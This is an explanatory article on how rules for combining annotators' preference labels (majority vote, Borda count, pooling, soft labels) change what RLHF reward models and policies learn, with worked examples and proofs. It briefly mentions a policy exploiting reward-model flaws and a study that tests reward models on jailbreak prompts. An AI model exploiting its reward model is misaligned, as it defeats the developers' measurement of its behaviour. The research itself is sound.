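# Majority vote, Borda count and averaging: how the rule for combining human preference labels changes what a reward model learns

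## How do several people's judgments become one training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators compare or score several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down rules for producing one. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. He describes it as now one stage of "post-training", alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. AI models now supply much of the preference data, but Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human data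 as a competitive asset.

Annotators often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports that its annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The model in training receives a single number for each answer, so some rule has to combine conflicting judgments into that number. Scholars of voting have known since the 18th century that reasonable rules can give different results from the same votes.

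### From judgments to a trained model

In the InstructGPT project, an annotator ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

The reward model learns from these pairs. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the reward r(y), for a response y. To connect rewards with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

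P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward margin (the difference between two rewards) of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Only the margins matter, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison in which an annotator preferred a to b, the loss is

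L = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when a's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when a's reward is lower by 1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

In the last step the developer trains the language model, now called the policy, to earn high rewards without straying far from the base model. The restraint matters because a policy that chases reward alone can exploit flaws in the reward model. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, the policy π should maximise

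E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when the two coincide. Lambert derives the solution by moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. The whole objective then equals a constant minus (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*), so the best policy is π* itself:

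π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(β · r(y))

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its sum over all responses to make the probabilities add to one. A larger β pushes the policy harder toward high rewards. (Lambert, and Ouyang and colleagues, use β for the inverse quantity, the weight on the penalty.) If the base model gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.29, the trained policy chooses the higher-reward response over the other 57% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues warn for this reason that small aggregation errors in the reward can become large errors in the model's behaviour.

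Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. As Lambert explains, DPO still fits an implicit reward under the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it faces the same problem of conflicting labels.

### Seven annotators, three responses

Annotators can choose between two responses, rank several, or give each a numeric rating. Ratings imply a ranking, and a ranking implies binary choices, but the choices don't determine the ratings. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as extra information. Some early projects asked annotators to rate on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response, then reduced the answer to a binary label.

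Suppose seven annotators rate three responses, A, B and C, from 1 to 10:

| Response | Four annotators | Two annotators | One annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 10 |

The vote share P(a ≻ b) is the fraction of annotators who prefer a to b. Here P(A ≻ B) = 4/7, P(A ≻ C) = 4/7 and P(B ≻ C) = 6/7.

The majority label for a pair records only which response most annotators preferred. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority. A beats both B and C by four votes to three, so it scores 2, while B scores 1 and C scores 0. Because A beats every other response, it is the Condorcet winner. There isn't always a Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

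Borda count awards points by rank. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the usual definition, in which an annotator's first choice among m options earns m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and the last none. B earns one point from each of the first four annotators, two from each of the next two and one from the last, for a total of 9, against 8 for A and 4 for C. Each response takes part in 14 pairwise votes, so dividing its points by 14 gives its Borda score, which is its average vote share against the other responses. Borda count takes the size of each victory into account, so B's six-to-one win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

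Copeland and Borda scores require only the vote shares, but calculating the mean or median rating (the median is the middle value when all seven are sorted) requires the individual ratings.

| | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda points | 8 | 9 | 4 | B |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.29 | B |
| Mean rating | 4.43 | 4.57 | 4.86 | C |
| Median rating | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |

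Each response wins under at least one rule, and ranking by mean rating reverses the majority order. C has the highest mean only because one annotator gave it a 10. If that annotator had given it a 6, its mean would have been 4.29, the lowest of the three.

Rankings alone can produce the same kind of split. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, picks A, and a third method, ranked pairs, picks B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, the founders of voting theory, began the argument over which of two candidates like A and B in the seven-annotator example deserves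 to win.

### Where the aggregation happens

A developer can combine the judgments with an explicit rule before training. The seven votes on A and B might become a majority label of 1 for A, or a soft label of 0.57, which is A's share of the vote. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook on image-generating systems, presents both a binary label and a value between 0 and 1 obtained from several raters. If people gave ratings instead, the developer might train the reward model to predict the mean.

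The other possibility is to take no vote and keep every annotator's comparison as its own training example, which gives pooled labels. The aggregation then takes place inside the loss. Write d for the reward margin of A over B. The seven comparisons of this pair contribute

−4 log σ(d) − 3 log σ(−d)

and this sum is smallest when σ(d) = 4/7, that is, when d = log(4/3) ≈ 0.29. The reward model ends up with a compromise between four people and three, though nobody chose one. When C joins, three rewards have to accommodate three vote shares at once, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting order follows Borda count. They call the annotator's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. Conitzer and colleagues describe fitting a reward model to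 such mixed data as an "intransparent" form of preference aggregation.

Pooling can hide disagreement altogether. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, to save money. If one contractor favours brief answers on some prompts and another favours thorough answers on similar ones, no pair has a split vote, yet the reward model still blends the two preferences as it generalises. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target where people disagree. They suggested that for text that affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

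RLHF differs from an election in several ways. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters normally judge a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas each annotator sees a small sample of unlimited possible responses. RLHF also has to produce a scoring function that works on responses nobody has judged. They therefore divide the task into generalising from the observed preferences and deciding how to combine them, and observe that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with the first.

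### Mistakes or different values?

The case for any of these rules depends on why the annotators disagree. They may disagree because one response really is best and some of them miss it. Voting is then a way to estimate which response is best. If each of seven annotators independently picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, the majority picks it 71% of the time.

With three or more responses, the possibility of annotator error no longer clearly favors majority rule. Condorcet argued that an option which beats every other by majority is the most likely to be the best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that this is not always true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. For the seven annotators, suppose that a true ranking exists, that all six possible rankings are equally likely at the start, and that each of the 21 pairwise judgments is correct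 independently with the same probability. If that probability is 70%, A is the best response with probability 62% and B with 37%. If it is 55%, B moves ahead, 44% to 40%, because when single judgments are that unreliable, B's larger vote total is better evidence than A's two narrow victories.

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. That makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money. No annotator has made a mistake, and there is no correct ranking to recover. A rule that ignores the lone 10 for C does well if that score is a slip, but it discards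 the most important fact in the data if the score comes from the one person for whom the answer matters greatly. Choosing a rule therefore means deciding how much weight to give to how many people prefer an answer, how widely acceptable it is, and how strongly people feel about it.

Evidence about real annotators does not fit neatly into these two cases. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark responses to locally relevant prompts as acceptable or unacceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, so a rule that keeps one winner would discard an answer most people accepted. This figure is weaker evidence of a clash of values than it may seem, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same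 pattern on about 80% of prompts. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence, as are cases such as the date of independence, where 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 marks the formation of Malaysia.

Some labels may reflect neither an error nor a value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that the error model is reasonable when one response is plainly better and annotators share a standard. But they argue that on contested questions, people also answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot, influenced by wording and order. Others interpret the question differently. For example, "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, in which case the remedy is a clearer question. In experiments on two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators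 reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of whose labels to count can therefore change the result whether the labels are combined by majority vote or by averaging.

Researchers have tried to separate mistakes from real differences in judgment statistically. Older methods estimate each annotator's competence and remove likely mistakes, while newer ones treat disagreement as information. *NUTMEG* (2025) combines the two approaches in a model that discounts unreliable annotators but allows each subpopulation its own correct answer. This kind of model needs several annotators to label the same item, and the consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose need the same annotator to answer equivalent questions more than once. Neither method can be used on a dataset with only one label per comparison.

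## What changes when each comparison is settled by majority vote before training?

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects train on majority labels and treat the rest of the vote as noise. Training on pooled labels leads to nearly the same rewards as training on soft labels. Majority labels widen the gaps between the responses' rewards, and with three or more responses they can change which response gets the highest reward.

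### What the loss keeps of a split vote

Suppose k of n annotators prefer a to b, so that the vote share is p = k/n, and write d for the reward margin r(a) − r(b). Pooled labels contribute

−k log σ(d) − (n − k) log σ(−d) = n · [−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)]

The expression in square brackets is the loss for a soft label of p. If every comparison has the same number of annotators, the two losses over the whole dataset differ only by the factor n, so the same rewards minimise both. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to replace counts of voters with proportions. If the number of annotators varies, pooling gives a comparison with ten labels twice the weight of one with five, but a developer can correct this by reweighting.

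The equivalence holds for the full dataset, but developers update a model on small batches, where single labels give noisier updates than vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, proved that drawing one annotator's label at random for each example gives the same expected loss as using the vote shares as a soft label, but adds variance to the gradient. For a choice between two responses, the label's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for one response. This is 0.24 for a four-to-three vote, 0.12 for six to one, and zero when everyone agrees. In their experiments on 10,000 images with labels from many people, redrawing the labels on every pass through the data did about as well as using soft labels.

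A majority label does change the target. The slope of the soft-label loss is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p. A pair whose rewards can move freely therefore settles at

d = log(p / (1 − p))

Let p be the share of votes for the winning response, and d the gap between its reward and the other response's. If the reward model trains on the vote share, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p, which is zero when d equals the logit of p. A majority label replaces p with 1, so the slope becomes σ(d) − 1. That is negative for every finite gap, so training can always lower the loss a little more by widening the gap.

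| Vote on a and b | Margin from the vote share | Shift in the policy's odds at β = 5 | Margin from a majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 0.29 | × 4.2 | no finite limit |
| 5–2 | 0.92 | × 98 | no finite limit |
| 6–1 | 1.79 | × 7,776 | no finite limit |
| 7–0 | no finite limit | no finite limit | no finite limit |

In practice, early stopping or regularisation halts the margin's growth. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)d² to the loss for a single pair, where d is the margin. With a majority label, the margin settles at 1.6 for λ = 0.1, at 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and at 5.2 for λ = 0.001, whether the vote was 4–3 or 6–1. With the vote share of a 4–3 split as the label, the same penalties give margins of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.29. So with majority labels, the size of the margin depends on a training setting rather than on how strongly the annotators agreed.

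The problem is worse in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the labels without a separately regularised reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which all the recorded labels for a pair favour the same response. The best-fitting policy then gives the other response zero probability, however heavy the penalty for moving away from the base model. A variant called identity preference optimization avoids this by training toward a fixed, finite margin between the two responses.

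### The case for voting when annotators make mistakes

Discarding the minority votes can remove annotators' mistakes. If each annotator is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of seven 87%. This reasoning, which goes back to Condorcet, assumes that each annotator is right more than half the time and that their errors are independent. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and if all the annotators are misled by the same confident but false answer, adding more of them doesn't help.

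The calculation shows that five labels are better than one, but it doesn't show that a developer who has five should reduce them to one by majority vote. A reward model trained on all five can average out errors itself. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compared training on every label with training on the majority vote, using a model where m annotators judge each example by the same underlying linear rule, with random errors. The Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward fits this setup, since each comparison depends on the difference between two responses' features.

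When the developer's assumption about the errors is right, keeping every label gives a more precise estimate than keeping only the majority vote. With m annotators, the variance of the estimated direction (the relative weights of the features) shrinks in proportion to 1/m with all the labels, but only to 1/√m with majority labels. For 25 annotators, that is roughly a 25-fold reduction against a fivefold one. This happens because a large panel's majority nearly always goes the same way unless the two options are close, so only the close cases, about 1/√m of the data, still carry information about the rule.

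The result reverses when the assumption about errors is wrong, for instance when the model treats all annotators alike but some are much less reliable than others. Cheng and colleagues found that the variance of the all-labels estimate then stops falling as annotators are added, while the majority-label estimate keeps improving at its slower rate. This is an argument for voting, since nobody knows exactly how annotators err.

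### The cost when annotators want different things

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the choice of label should depend on the annotators' role. If they apply the developers' policy on the developers' behalf, disagreement is noise and a binary label is usually appropriate. If they provide evidence about a fact, Condorcet's reasoning may also justify a binary label. If they provide evidence about a community's standards, the split itself is what needs estimating, and Coyne recommends using the vote share. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) similarly argues that, for classifiers in general, the distribution of people's labels is a better target than the most common label when people systematically disagree.

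Suppose 60% of people prefer concise answers to thorough ones for some type of question. The developer collects many comparisons of this type and asks a new, randomly chosen panel of five about each. The majority favours the concise answer in 68% of comparisons. A reward model that generalises across these comparisons therefore overstates the preference, learning a margin of 0.77 instead of 0.41. At β = 5, the policy's odds of giving a concise answer shift by a factor of about 46 instead of 8.

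| Panel size | Majority labels for the concise answer | Learned margin | Shift in odds at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | × 8 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.61 | × 21 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.77 | × 46 |
| 7 | 71% | 0.90 | × 88 |
| 25 | 85% | 1.71 | × 5,000 |

Cheng and colleagues derived the general form of this effect. A model trained on majority labels is calibrated to the probability that a panel of m annotators, rather than one annotator, chooses a response, so the fitted scale grows roughly with √m. A developer who enlarges the panels to hear more people therefore ends up with a policy that gives the minority's answer less often.

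If all the panels have the same size, lowering β can offset most of the inflation. With panels of five, the learned margin is 1.9 times too large for a 60% majority and 2.2 times too large for a 90% majority, so halving β would bring both close to their proper values. But this works only while the reward model averages over many panels. If it fits each majority label individually, a 4–3 vote and a 6–1 vote are the same training example, and no value of β can distinguish them.

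A vote share can be worth keeping even if the people behind it don't hold fixed opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone would choose one response over another in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be defensible. A majority label would turn it into an absolute preference.

Coyne also considers annotators who act as representatives with authority to decide, like a small legislature. Such bodies usually settle disputes by majority rule, which the losers have reason to accept partly because they can hope to win other votes. This defence is weaker if the same minority of annotators loses on prompt after prompt.

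### Why majority labels lead to Copeland scores

Majority labels exaggerate the margin between two responses but normally don't change their order, whereas with three or more responses they can change the order too. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, proved that a reward model trained on majority labels ranks responses by their Copeland scores, provided it can assign any reward to any response. Pooled labels produce the Borda order instead. For the seven annotators and their three responses, the top response is therefore A with majority labels but B with pooled labels.

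The proof is short. Let wᵢ be response i's Copeland score, its number of majority wins. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to rᵢ to zero gives

wᵢ = Σ σ(rᵢ − rₖ), summed over all k other than i

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for response i. If we add σ(rᵢ − rᵢ) = ½ to both sides, the sum runs over all responses, including i. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of reward for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. This argument works only if every pair has a majority label, with no ties.

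It also assumes that the loss has a finite minimum, which is false whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Such a response beats all n − 1 opponents, but its n − 1 values of σ are each below 1, so they cannot add up to n − 1. More generally, Ford proved in 1957 that a finite fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item, a condition given in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022). No chain can lead to an item that has never lost. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that the best fit would give such an item an infinite score.

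A standard repair preserves the result. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a way of fitting the model that is equivalent to giving each competitor two fictitious games, one won and one lost. If the fictitious opponent has a reward of 0, the equation becomes

wᵢ + 1 = Σ σ(rᵢ − rₖ) + 2σ(rᵢ)

A finite solution now always exists, and the same argument as before shows that the rewards follow the Copeland order. For the seven annotators, the rewards are 0.91 for A, 0 for B and −0.91 for C. A leads B by as much as B leads C, although A beat B by 4–3 and B beat C by 6–1. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds the majority step into the loss, using a function that flattens out once one response is clearly ahead. It also needs a regulariser to keep the rewards finite.

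Xiao and colleagues list four properties that the Copeland order guarantees when every annotator has a complete ranking:

- **Condorcet consistency.** A Condorcet winner comes first, because it has n − 1 wins and every other response has lost at least once.
- **Majority consistency.** A response that more than half the annotators rank first comes first, since it is also a Condorcet winner.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If the majority preferences form a ranking, its top response has n − 1 wins, the next n − 2, and so on down, so the rule returns that ranking.
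- **Pareto optimality.** If every annotator prefers a to b, then anyone who puts b above a third response puts a above it too. So a beats everything that b beats, and b as well.

Of these four properties, pooled labels guarantee only Pareto optimality, and they violate the other three in the seven-annotator example. Ge and colleagues showed that majority labels can violate Pareto optimality when the reward must be a linear function of the responses' features.

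In exchange for these guarantees, majority voting ignores the size of each victory, so a single vote can change the outcome. If one of the four annotators who narrowly prefer A (by 6 points to 5) changed their mind, B would beat A 4–3 and take first place with two wins. Under pooled labels, the same change would only widen B's existing lead. Majority labels also cost more to collect, and Xiao and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs many more annotators.

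### Does having one annotator per comparison explain why RLHF works?

Xiao and colleagues use their result to explain why ordinary RLHF has worked well in practice, even though it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first if it follows Borda count. They argue that usually only one annotator labels each comparison, so every recorded vote share is 0 or 1 and pooled labels are identical to majority labels. Standard training then ranks responses by their wins among the recorded labels, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons receives the highest reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats this conclusion, also assuming one annotator per comparison.

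The theorem holds for the labels in the dataset, but the winner there may not be the response that most people prefer, because a randomly chosen annotator may hold the minority view. Xiao and colleagues do not calculate how often the two winners coincide, but we can do so for the seven-annotator example. If the developer sends each of the three comparisons to one annotator, chosen at random each time, A wins both of its recorded comparisons with probability 4/7 × 4/7.

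| Winner among the recorded labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, the Condorcet winner among all seven annotators | 33% |
| B | 37% |
| C | 6% |
| None, because the labels form a cycle | 24% |

So A comes first only a third of the time, less often than B. The average number of recorded wins is 8/7 for A, 9/7 for B and 4/7 for C. These are the Borda points divided by seven, so single labels reproduce the Borda order on average.

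The mismatch grows with the number of responses. If 60% of people prefer one response to each of its rivals, and each comparison again goes to a different random annotator, the chance that this response wins all its recorded comparisons is 22% with four responses in total and 1.7% with nine.

In the InstructGPT project, by contrast, one contractor ranked all the responses to a prompt, so the recorded labels match that person's ranking. If that contractor were chosen at random from the seven, A would come first 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. This is better for A, but the result still depends on who gets the prompt.

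The reward model also blends different people's labels across similar prompts, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh proved that the expected loss from one random label per comparison equals the soft-label loss. To the extent that the reward model generalises, training on single labels therefore gives the same result as training on vote shares, which is Borda count. The majority properties hold exactly only if the model memorises each label, and then they describe the opinions of whoever was asked. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiments suggest that memorisation is a real possibility. Keeping the same random labels for 50 passes at a time, instead of redrawing them on each pass, worsened the model's loss against the full distribution of human labels from 0.50 to 0.67. In a preference dataset with one label per comparison, the labels stay fixed throughout training.

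The single-annotator assumption is therefore a weak explanation of RLHF's success. A simpler explanation follows from Halpern and colleagues' observation that these methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. When nearly everyone prefers the same responses, the rule for combining their labels makes little difference.

### Reproducing the split in the model's answers

A language model can give different answers on different occasions, so it doesn't have to pick a winner. Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative goal that they call preference matching. If three of five people prefer one response and two prefer the other, the model should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. For more than two responses, they require probabilities that satisfy

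π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)) = P(a ≻ b)

for every pair, whenever such probabilities exist. They exist only if the vote shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For the seven annotators they do not. The odds are 4 to 3 for A over B and 6 to 1 for B over C, which would require odds of 8 to 1 for A over C, but the actual vote was 4–3.

For such cases, Xiao and colleagues suggest dividing the annotators into groups whose preferences do fit the model, finding the matching probabilities for each group, and averaging them in proportion to group size. If each annotator forms a separate group, every response receives a probability equal to its share of first places, here 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C. The result depends on how the annotators are divided, although Xiao and colleagues state that it doesn't. For example, two people with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A split evenly on every pair, so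 as one group they give each response a third. As two groups, they give A and C half each and B nothing. The averaging formula leaves open whether a response that is everybody's second choice should ever appear, which is a question of values.

Preference matching also requires a change to the last stage of training. Under the usual objective, the output depends on the base model and β as well as the vote. For a 60–40 split, the correct margin is 0.41. With that margin and a base model that gives both responses equally often, the policy gives the majority's choice 60% of the time at β = 1 but 88% at β = 5. If the base model favours the minority's choice four to one, the majority's choice appears only 27% of the time at β = 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this distortion persists even when the reward model represents human preferences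 perfectly. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "preference collapse", minority views disappear from the output.

The proposed correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are:

maximise E[r(y)] + H(π), which gives π(y) ∝ exp(r(y))

The odds between two responses are then exp(0.41) = 1.5, or 60 to 40. This works only if the reward model learned from vote shares. Training it on majority labels from panels of five would give 68 to 32, and a reward model that memorised majority labels would produce the winning response almost every time. The change also removes the pull toward the base model, so only the reward keeps the policy away from bad text.

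Matching the split in annotators' votes suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 40% of annotators prefer an answer because they share a misconception, a policy that matches the split will repeat the misconception 40% of the time. A majority label would do better in this case.

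## Why does training on pooled comparisons rank responses by Borda count?

With three or more responses, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces every vote share. Minimizing the logistic loss on pooled labels then matches each response's average predicted win rate to its average vote share, even if this makes some predictions for particular pairs wrong. A response's average vote share is its Borda score, so the rewards end up in Borda order.

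### The theorem

Fix one prompt. The developer draws two responses, y and z, independently from a distribution D over the candidates and asks a randomly chosen annotator which is better. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score for this setting as

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D

A response compared with itself counts as half a win. When D gives every candidate the same probability, this convention changes the scores slightly but not their order.

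If the rewards r minimise the expected loss, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′). This theorem requires that D include every candidate, that there be unlimited labels (so that recorded vote shares equal the population's), and that the reward model can give any response any reward. Real reward models break the last condition because they give similar texts similar rewards. The loss must also have a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with uniform sampling, adding a small penalty on the squared rewards guarantees a minimum without changing the order.

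The annotators' choices don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model for this ranking to hold. *Aggregation* lists a correct Bradley–Terry model as a condition for the corresponding result about direct preference optimization, but the proof never uses it. The chapter also describes the trained policy as raising each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score, but the theorem establishes only the order.

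### The proof

For a single pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward margin is the model's predicted vote share minus the real one. Raising r(y) changes y's margin over every other response at once, so the slope for r(y) averages these errors:

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response. Since D(y) is positive, the average error must be zero, and therefore

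Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The left side is the average vote share that y receives, and the right side is the average share that the model predicts for y. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the equation can hold even when the model's prediction for every pair is wrong.

Let f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))], the average vote share the model would predict for a response with reward t. This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because σ does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward. The proof for majority labels and Copeland scores had the same form, with majority wins in place of vote shares.

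### Fitting the seven annotators' votes

For the seven annotators, set C's reward to 0 and let each pair appear equally often. The condition for A and the condition for B are

σ(r_A − r_B) + σ(r_A) = 4/7 + 4/7

σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_B) = 3/7 + 6/7

The solution is about 0.82 for A and 1.02 for B.

| Pair | Annotators' vote share | Model's prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 57.1% | 44.9% | −12.2 |
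| A over C | 57.1% | 69.4% | +12.2 |
| B over C | 85.7% | 73.5% | −12.2 |

The model predicts that A beats B only 45% of the time, although 57% of the annotators chose A. The three errors are the same size because each response is in two pairs, and its two errors have to cancel.

The votes on C cause the reversal. Taken separately, the three votes imply margins of 0.29 for A over B, 0.29 for A over C and 1.79 for B over C. The two margins over C imply that B leads A by 1.50, but the direct vote puts A ahead by 0.29. No set of three scores can match all three margins, so the fit is a compromise in which B leads A by 0.20.

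Training the policy then enlarges this small lead. If the base model gives the three responses equally often, the trained policy chooses B 46% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 10. As the developer relaxes the KL penalty, all of the policy's probability moves to the Borda winner in the limit, according to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025).

With limited data, chance can change the order. If the developer collects 100 labels per pair, each from an annotator chosen at random from the seven, B gets the higher reward about 88% of the time. With 1,000 labels per pair, B almost always does.

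The order also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Under the definition above,

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = (1 − 5 · D(C)) / 14

so A ranks above B whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses. Developers often draw the candidates from the base model. That model then influences the result twice, first by determining which responses annotators compare and again through the KL penalty. *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may oversample long or controversial responses, which changes the implicit voting rule. And if the pipeline doesn't draw the two responses independently, for instance because it pairs long answers with other long answers, each response faces its own mix of opponents. The function f then differs from one response to the next, and the proof no longer works.

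### From rankings to Borda points

When a developer splits a ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs, the response in place k beats the K − k responses below it. Borda count awards that place K − k points, one for each win.

The seven annotators' rankings yield 21 comparisons, of which A wins 8, B wins 9 and C wins 4, matching their Borda points. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives a response's Borda points as half the sum of its vote margins against all the others, plus n(m − 1)/2, where n is the number of voters and m the number of options. B loses to A by one vote and beats C by five, so its total margin is 4 and it gets 4/2 + 7 = 9 points.

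Complete rankings also meet the theorem's balance condition, because every annotator compares every pair once. Rankings of different lengths don't meet it, since third place counts as one win in a list of four and six wins in a list of nine. The longer list also contributes six times as many comparisons, so it has more weight in training unless the developer divides each ranking's loss by its number of pairs.

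### From chess tournaments to hidden context

The result predates RLHF and the name "Bradley–Terry". The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proposed the same model for measuring the strength of chess players in a paper that later authors date to either 1928 or 1929. The statistician Glickman recounts in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo proved that if all players meet equally often and a finite fit exists, ranking them by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking them by total score. Zermelo was mainly interested in tournaments where some players had met more often than others, because total scores are then a poor guide to strength.

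Lester Ford rediscovered the result in 1957. In 1963 Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved a converse, that among models in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two strengths, only the logistic one has this property. With any other curve, each pair's error in the slope is weighted by an amount that depends on the margin, so the errors no longer reduce to a plain average. A developer who replaced the logistic function with another curve, such as the normal curve, could not rely on getting the Borda order.

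Halpern and colleagues say the early authors assumed that the results came from players with fixed strengths, as in the model. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern theorem. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF, where results are inconsistent mainly because people disagree.

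The term "hidden context" covers the annotator's identity, random lapses of judgment, differences in the labelling instructions, and facts that only the annotator can see, such as the date. All of these enter the loss as variation in the label that the model cannot explain, so the theorem applies to all of them, not only to disagreement between people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the case of mixed instructions on a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one half of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick an AI model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined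 one in 25%. These results show that unrecorded instructions matter, but almost any way of blending the labels would produce a figure between the two extremes. Better evidence for the theorem comes from a simulation with known utilities, in which the learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores.

As a remedy, they trained reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each response. A wide range is a sign of hidden context. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13% in the better of two versions. That version agreed with annotators about helpfulness 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model.

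### Should a third response affect the other two?

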